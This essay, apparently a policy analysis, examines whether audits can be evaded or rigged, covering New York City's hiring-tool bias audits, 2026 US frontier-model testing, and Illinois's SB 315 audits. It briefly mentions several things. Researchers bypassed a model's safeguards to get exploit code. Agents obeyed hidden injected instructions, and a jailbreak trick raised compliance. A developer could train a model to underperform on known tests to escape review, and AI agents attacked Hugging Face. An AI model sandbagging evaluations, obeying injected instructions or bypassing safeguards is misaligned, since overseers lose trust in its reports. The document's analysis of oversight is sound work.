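New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that score, classify or recommend job applicants or employees up for promotion and "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a program substantially assists or replaces human judgment if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

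Whether the law applies therefore depends on how the employer uses the score as well as on the software. The law applies if an employer bases 40% of its decision on a program's score and 30% each on an interview and a work sample. If the same employer, with the same software and applicants, counts all three equally, the score no longer outweighs the others, and the law applies only if the employer lets the score overrule them.

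An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or the vendor hires the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the enforcing agency's guide to the law, confirms that auditors do not need the agency's approval.

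The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but this law does not require the employer to offer one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

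The audit has to report how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. For each group, the auditor calculates:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a low ratio does not settle whether an employer broke the law.

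Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's rules include a hypothetical example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Under this law, an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. The agency's guide says the law requires no specific action whatever the audit shows, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

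In one sense, then, the city fixed the result openly, because every properly completed and published audit lets the employer use the software. Any protection must come from people who read the numbers. Applicants might avoid an employer with a low ratio, and federal officials or lawyers might investigate it.

Even an accurate ratio can be misleading. When a tool gives scores, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick and colleagues object to this because employers choose their own cut-offs. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio at that cut-off is 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33, which the required audit would not reveal.

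### 391 employers and 18 audits

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

Nobody knows how many of the other 95% were using a covered tool, so nobody knows how many were breaking the law. If only 5% of all the employers were using one, every one of them may have published its audit. If half were, about nine in ten of those had failed to publish. The website search would have given the same result in both cases.

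Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an investigator who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. The employer may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have put the report where applicants can't find it. It may also have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

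An employer may have no audit because the law led it to avoid AI hiring tools. One employer told the researchers that it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers had avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law.

The 5% figure comes from employers that tend to hire Cornell graduates, so it may not hold for shops or warehouses. But a larger sample would not have solved the main problem. Wright and colleagues suggest changing the definition so that the law covers any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would leave employers less room to decide for themselves that they need no audit.

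### How accurate audits can add up to a false picture

The published audits looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected falling below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market violated the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Another employer published an audit with low ratios for two groups, then took it down before the Cornell search began.

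An employer has a reason to do this, because a low ratio on its website could help federal investigators or a rejected applicant's lawyer build a discrimination case. Losing that case might cost far more than the city's fine, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A lawyer may reasonably advise the employer not to publish the ratio and to risk the fine.

Selective publication can greatly distort the record. Suppose that 100 employers have their tools audited honestly, and that 40 of the audits contain a low ratio. If employers publish 90% of the favourable audits and 10% of the unfavourable ones, the public sees 54 favourable audits and four unfavourable ones. Only 7% of the published audits contain a low ratio, compared with 40% of all the audits, and checking the arithmetic in all 58 would find no errors.

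The definition of a covered tool is vague, so an employer that publishes no audit can plausibly say it didn't need one. If everyone knew which employers had to publish an audit, readers could treat a missing report as a bad sign, and hiding a bad audit would be much less useful.

Later evidence is less one-sided. Gerchick and colleagues gathered all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is closer to the earlier finding than it looks, because that finding counted individual ratios, and a full audit on the city's model has 23 of them. If 9 in 386 ratios were low and were scattered at random, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one. Still, many employers evidently did publish numbers that a hostile lawyer could use. Some employers probably hide bad audits, but the practice is far from universal, and Wright and colleagues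 acknowledge that their data cannot prove it happens.

Because audits are required every year, a missing report should be easier to notice. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. The other employers may have stopped using the software, missed the deadline or withheld new results they disliked. The city has no central collection of audits, and some employers or auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. The comparison therefore depended on researchers having saved copies.

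### Audits with little chance of a bad result

Some of the published audits could hardly have detected bias. The rules normally require data from actual applicants but allow "test data" when there is too little real data, and the agency has set no requirements for test data. About 16% of the reports used it. In some cases, according to Gerchick and colleagues, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.

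Random scores put roughly half of every group above the median, so with enough invented applicants all the ratios come out near 1. The ratios would be the same even if the real software rejected every woman who applied. This is the closest example in the New York record to a result fixed in advance. It does not show that anyone chose the method in order to pass, since a vendor with a new product may have had no real applicants to test it on. Another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. That could mean that the tool was fair or that the data could not have revealed a bias.

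A more common problem is missing information. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Auditors leave these people out of the calculation. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose that another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio would still be 0.8. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would actually be 40 out of 150, and their ratio would be 0.53. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the women's rate would be 90 out of 150, which would make them the most selected group, with a ratio of 1.

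Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. They concede that this is unlikely. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share would fall to 28%.

The rules also do not settle how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out. An employer can rely on an audit of data pooled from several companies, even though its own applicants may make up very little of the data. An auditor who wanted to please a client would therefore have many lawful ways to do so. Although the law does not require a verdict, one auditor declared that tools had "passed", sometimes when race or sex was unknown for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick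 and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may be lenient, or its clients may not publish failures.

### What the state auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

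The department found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say that these violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and wrote about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so the company may have written some of the audits in question. Their account is still quite critical, and it agrees with DLA Piper's on the main figures.

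Some errors should have been easy to spot. An impact ratio cannot be higher than 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the rules require. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparison. The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for its reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but according to DLA Piper it didn't use the workbook or consult the office.

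The comparison between one problem and 17 has limits. The 17 were only potential violations, and the Comptroller's staff may have been too strict. The department took its 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits, so neither review covered employers that published nothing. Both reviews were essentially procedural checks of whether employers had followed the rules, and neither remeasured how the software treated applicants.

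The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's public information line, and posing as people with a complaint about hiring software. Three-quarters of these calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools.

This matters because the department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving it no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that it could have looked for violations itself and rarely did. Either way, relying on complaints was a poor strategy, because a rejected applicant seldom knows that software made the decision, let alone whether the employer gave the software's score more weight than the interview.

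### The city's response

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its limited resources justified relying on complaints. The first point is weak, because a department that loses most complaints and misses most possible violations will see little evidence.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and record complaints properly, train its staff, check that employers renew their audits every year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them, so it did not commit to checking whether the complaints it receives give a fair picture. It also declined to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller's staff had found,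 though it said it might look at some of them.

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's note, describes changes at the department in 2026. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, built a reputation for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor has increased the department's budget and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division. The note advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and public report on how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

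More staff could make a real difference to a law that hardly anyone was enforcing, but the department must also police subscriptions, hidden fees and personalised pricing. The city also has a mixed record on promised improvements. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports on a separate review of the city government's own use of AI. By August 2026 the city had only partly carried out recommendations the Comptroller made in 2023.

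### Telling avoidance from fixed results

The New York evidence shows quite clearly that checking was weak, and that some employers probably avoided the law. Employers can decide that the law does not cover them, auditors say some clients paid for audits and then withheld them, and the department missed most of the possible violations in published audits. None of this proves that an auditor and a client agreed on a result beforehand. Most published audits could be honest calculations from incomplete data, and the audits with random scores may have been a clumsy response to having no data.

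Different records would help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The employer does not need an audit | Hiring records show that recruiters often depart from the software's ranking |
| The employer avoids the law | Recruiters nearly always follow the ranking, although the employer says it is a minor factor |
| The employer hides a bad result | The auditor's files contain a finished report that the employer never published |
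| The auditor made honest mistakes | A repeat calculation gives different ratios, sometimes better for the client and sometimes worse |
| The auditor fixed the result | The mistakes nearly always favour the client, or messages from before the audit specify the ratio it should report |

The auditors' files would be the best place to start. The 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected came from only 11 known audit firms, so the department could ask each firm for a list of all its audits under the law, published or not. The lists would show how many audits employers had withheld and whether those had lower ratios than the published ones. According to WilmerHale, the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but an audit firm might dispute that this power covers its client files.

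Checking the auditors' work should also be easier here than for most AI evaluations, because an impact ratio is simple division once everyone agrees which applicants and groups to count. The department could take the original applicant records from a random sample of audits and have someone else recalculate the ratios. It could also give every audit firm the same set of records with a known ratio of, say, 0.6, presented as a job from an ordinary client, and ask any firm that reported 0.9 to explain the difference.

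## The US government's 2026 model testing and the question of pretext

Few people outside the US government and some AI companies know how federal officials review the most capable AI models before release, whereas anyone can look up the impact ratios that New York employers have published. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October Lawfare article, the public does not know, among other things, which models the review covers, who may read its rules, or whether companies can still share models with other governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued to obtain the rules. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

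AI developers usually want to pass a test, so the obvious worry is that it will be fixed in their favour. A government that can hold a model back could also use a test to exclude, as Australian officials did. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable Claude models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. Officials said they were protecting national security, but critics think they may have had other motives.

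### A voluntary review with a classified threshold

President Trump signed the order behind the review, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days.

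The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists stronger cybersecurity and protection of critical infrastructure among the order's aims. Officials had a specific reason to worry, because Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking.

Testing under the order is formally voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. But a company has little choice if it expects the government to block its model for declining. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could block a model.

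### How Anthropic lost two models for nearly three weeks

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

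Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit could write it, including Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5.

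If Anthropic's tests were sound, the exploit was no evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

The government could reply that the report mattered because of what it revealed about the safeguards. Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and researchers who have found one small gap may soon find a larger one. This is a reasonable argument for restricting Fable 5, but a weaker one for restricting Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and was available only to selected partners.

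Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people, and Lutnick had decided that the safeguards were appropriate. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

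OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but instead gave it to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

### The government's reasons and the critics' case

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order against Anthropic at a House hearing in July, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). A member of Congress asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House first. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". When she asked whether his bureau had done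 its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that recalling a model over one narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic had a commercial interest in restoring access to its models.

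Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a mismatch between the order and the rule Lutnick cited for it. The rule concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. A Canadian on a work visa at Anthropic would have needed a licence. The mismatch could have an innocent explanation, since an online service can't easily tell a Russian intelligence officer from a Canadian. But the essay also expresses doubt that letting someone send questions to a model counts as an export.

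Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and wanted to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The center is a left-leaning think tank, but libertarians object too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

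Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. The treatment of OpenAI also suggests that officials were not simply punishing Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order.

Kessler's testimony supports another suspicion, that the order was partly meant to make other companies cooperate. He told the committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the pathway in the executive order. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic promised, among other things, to work with the government on how it releases future models. The department reserved the right to restrict the models again if Anthropic broke its promises. None of this rules out a sincere worry about hacking, because an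 official can think a model is dangerous and also welcome the pressure that restricting it puts on other companies.

### How the Supreme Court recognised a pretext

The Supreme Court dealt with mixed motives of this kind in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). An earlier commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, had announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question in December 2017 because it needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act.

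Records from the lawsuit showed that the idea had started with Ross. He had wanted the question since taking office early in 2017, and his staff tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and the office that runs the immigration courts to ask for it. Ross then approached the attorney general himself, and the Justice Department sent its request. When the Census Bureau proposed another way to get better citizenship data, the Justice Department declined to meet about it.

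Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a majority of five that the voting-rights explanation "seems to have been contrived". The Court sent the decision back to the department, which soon dropped the question. A different majority in the same case held that Ross had the power to ask about citizenship and that his choice was reasonable on the evidence. The Court objected only to the false explanation, because judges cannot review an agency's reasons if the agency does not give its real ones.

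Roberts set limits on this test. An official may have political motives and further reasons that he doesn't state. Judges should normally look only at the agency's own file, unless there is a strong showing of bad faith. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down a decision with an adequate reason merely because it doubted the reason was sincere.

By this standard, Kessler's remark about "tools" would not be enough to show pretext. A challenger would need evidence that the security explanation was made up, for example that officials decided to restrict Anthropic first and looked for a danger afterwards.

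A challenger would also struggle to get that far in court, because the census case rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary agency decisions, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from that review. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, arguing among other things that what a model writes is information the government may not restrict in this way. OpenAI had no order to challenge, because it had agreed to a request.

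### What evidence would settle the question

CAISI's written assessment, if one exists, would be the most useful document. If the center described a serious risk from Fable 5 before Lutnick's letter went out at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, that would strongly support the government. If it wrote the assessment later, or had already judged the risk to be small, the stated reason would be hard to believe. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong", but it does not say when they first reached that view.

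The lack of reasons in Lutnick's letter is weak evidence of a pretext. The bureau can use this kind of letter to tell a company confidentially that it needs a licence, so an honest official might have written an equally short one. Kessler also said that, unlike ordinary licences, such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. If those departments had reviewed the order, their files might show what officials believed at the time.

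Investigators could also compare how the government treated similar models, much as earlier investigators compared the papers that Southern registrars had accepted and rejected. Anthropic says that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could do everything described in the Amazon report. Investigators could check whether officials tested those models and what they decided about them. Officials might have a good reason for any difference in treatment if neither model had anything as capable as Mythos 5 behind its safeguards.

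The bargaining over the models' return may show what officials wanted. A demand that Anthropic drop its dispute with the Defense Department would be strong evidence of a pretext, but neither Anthropic's account of its promises nor the reported terms of the 30 June letter include one.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI had already been accused of political bias in September 2025, over an evaluation that it did publish. The evaluation compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers and used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others it had built with universities and federal agencies.

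| What CAISI found | What an outsider needs to repeat it |
|---|---|
| The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model | The public benchmarks and the private ones |
| One American model cost 35% less, on average, for similar performance | The prices at the time |
| AI agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work | The simulated tasks and the hidden instructions |
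| With a common trick for getting around safeguards, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models | The requests and the exact trick |
| DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | The questions and the marking guide |

The charge that the evaluation was political had some basis. In its AI Action Plan two months earlier, the administration had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with party talking points. When the results came out, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and warned against relying on foreign AI. Eric Hartford, who develops openly available models, called the evaluation political. He pointed out that it had found no hidden code or secret transfer of data in DeepSeek's models. He also argued that weak safeguards matter less in a model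 that people download, because they can add their own.

In CAISI's defence, an instruction about what to look for does not fix the result. If DeepSeek's models had repeated few party narratives, the same questions would have shown that. But the choice of questions limits what the result means, because a test about Chinese propaganda alone can't show whether American models repeat their own government's falsehoods.

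Outside evidence supports the finding about safeguards, but not Lutnick's explanation for it. Earlier in 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1 model, and all 50 got past its safeguards. The same prompts had a 96% success rate on Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from the American company Meta. Weak safeguards may therefore have more to do with how a developer trains and releases a model than with the developer's country. Outsiders could test this by running CAISI's security tests on gpt-oss, which is also American and free to download.

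So outsiders can repeat part of the evaluation. They can get exact copies of DeepSeek's models and use the public benchmarks, but they don't have access to the private ones. OpenAI and Anthropic can also change or withdraw the models they run on their own servers, which would make the evaluation harder to repeat. Even a partial repeat would reveal a large invented gap, which may be one reason to believe that CAISI didn't invent one.

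Outsiders may get fewer chances to do this. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the June order.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The government finished its framework around the end of July and told companies in August that it would not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". In September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that even the companies that had seen the framework were essentially relying on memory of it.

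The government sent Protect Democracy 132 pages of records in September. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October the government withheld everything else it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the 30 withheld records, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have early access.

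Secrecy makes it hard to detect when officials move a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is covered if it scores 70 on the NSA's benchmark, and a model from a company that officials dislike scores 62. If they then lower the threshold to 60, the company learns only that its model is covered. Secrecy would also keep an official who hadn't changed the threshold from proving it. The Australian officer had similar power because he could choose any language for the test, although the person taking it at least knew which language he had chosen.

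A secret list of partners creates a similar problem. Conner imagines a government that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses the other. He does not claim this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

The government has good security reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A hacking benchmark may reveal unpatched vulnerabilities or useful attack methods. A developer who knew the questions could also train a model to do badly on them to escape review, much as Meta prepared for searches it knew Japanese regulators would run. The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that it had drawn the trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists. Attackers could also use a published list of partners to find organisations worth breaking into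 to steal access.

Secrecy also predated 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that earlier agreements giving the government access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not provide for public transparency. But those agreements came before the government had forced a company to withdraw a model.

The case for hiding the rules and thresholds is weaker. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified while publishing the level of computing power or ability that triggers a review, as export rules for hardware already do with processor speed. Some developers might then aim for a score just below the threshold, so officials would need to retest models that fell just below it. Hiding the rules can also harm security, since Semafor reports that companies that have not seen the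 framework may decide not to take part.

If a threshold must stay secret, officials could still prove that they had not changed it. Before each test, they could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document that sets the threshold. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the text but would no longer match if anyone changed a word. A judge or a congressional committee with security clearance could later check the document against the code. The check would show that officials had chosen the threshold before they saw the score, but not whether the threshold was sensible.

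Investigators with clearance could also compare the government's results with those of other testers. Anthropic says the UK AI Security Institute and several private groups tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. If their findings were close to CAISI's, it would be harder to argue that CAISI had fixed its own in advance.

The administration has since asked companies to accept outside checks. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a commitment at the end of September to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The commitment is not legally binding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and company leaders agreed to a deadline of the end of that month for hiring the auditors.

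## Illinois's required AI audits and the laws that would go further

In September 2026, six AI companies promised independent audits, but no court can enforce that promise. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require the largest developers to undergo such audits from the start of 2028. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), Illinois is the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models.

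Nobody has carried out one of these audits yet. But earlier cases suggest how a developer might obtain an undeserved clean report, and the text of the law shows which of those methods would still work.

### Who needs an audit, and of what

The engrossed bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. California and New York use the same computing threshold, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's summary (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

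A company can't easily dispute whether it meets these thresholds. In New York City, nobody could tell whether an employer without a bias audit needed one. In Illinois, large developers must file a disclosure statement every year from 2027, and the state's emergency management agency will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can compare that list with the published audits, so a missing audit should be obvious. But if a developer learns to train an equally dangerous model with fewer operations than the computing threshold, the law won't cover that model.

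The law covers catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as expert help with weapons, cyberattacks without human supervision, and a model evading its developer's control. As in California, each large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it.

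Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this part of the law. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and list the auditor's conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company that just qualifies, a $3 million penalty is 0.6% of its $500 million annual revenue.

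### An empty framework

The auditor checks whether the developer followed a framework that the developer wrote itself. The law lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, but it doesn't set those thresholds. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run one test of bioweapons knowledge and to delay any model that scores above 95%. Its next model scores 80%, and the developer releases it. The auditor would have to report that the developer had followed its framework, even if a score of 80% meant serious danger.

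*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's similar law, defends letting companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the technical expertise and AI changes so fast that fixed rules might soon be out of date. Published frameworks also give lawmakers evidence for writing better rules later. This is a reasonable argument for starting this way, but when companies design their own practices, a clean audit will be little evidence of safety until somebody has judged the framework.

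Publication helps with that because outside researchers can read a framework and object to a threshold of 95%. The developer must also summarise its test results before or when it releases a model, so readers would see the 80%.

It is harder to show that a developer has broken a vague promise than a lax one. If a developer promises in its framework only that managers will "consider" the test results, the auditor can hardly find a deviation. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of not publishing risk tiers because OpenAI had specifically promised to assign them. Other companies may conclude that they should promise less. Where a developer has deviated from the law, the auditor must recommend improvements to how the company ensures compliance. This doesn't cover the thresholds themselves, so an auditor who thinks they are absurd has no duty to say so.

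The law does better against a developer that moves a threshold after seeing a score. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could still raise the threshold, release the model and publish its justification a few weeks later, but the change would become public, and an auditor with the dated test records could find out whether the score came first.

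The audited part of the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this clause might extend the audit beyond procedure. An auditor could argue that checking compliance includes checking whether the company's safety claims are true, which might require new tests. The developer could answer that the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. It will probably take a determined auditor or a lawsuit to settle how far the clause reaches.

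### A friendly auditor

The law forbids a developer from making an auditor's pay depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor also needs experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. These rules should prevent crude arrangements, such as a bonus for a clean report.

But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there, and it can hire someone else next year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer, and that it has a 90% chance of being hired again after a clean report but a 40% chance after a critical one. An honest critical report would then lower the firm's expected profit by $500,000 in the following year alone, even though no payment depends on the result. Few developers are large enough to need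 an audit, so the firm would have trouble replacing a lost client.

CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as a new class of professionals who audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, so that they can fix any problems. This is good advice for an honest company, but a dishonest one could use trial audits to find a lenient auditor, by trying several firms and keeping the one that found the least. The law does not require a developer to disclose that it dismissed an earlier auditor.

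A company can also give an evaluator free access to its models. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The Illinois rule on pay would allow the free access, since it did not depend on what METR found. Without it, METR might have had to do a smaller investigation. But a company that decides how much computing an evaluator gets has some control over how thorough the evaluation is.

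SB 315 offers few ways to notice when an auditor is too lenient. It does not provide for back-checks or planted cases, and its civil penalties apply to developers, not auditors. The lead auditor has to sign the report, so a scandal could ruin the lead auditor's reputation, but only if someone discovers that the report was wrong.

An employee of the developer might know that a safety review was a formality. But the Illinois law, like California's SB 53, protects employees who report to the authorities or within the company, not those who tell an outside auditor. An engineer who tells the auditor therefore has no express protection, even though the auditor is best placed to check the claim.

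### What the state can read

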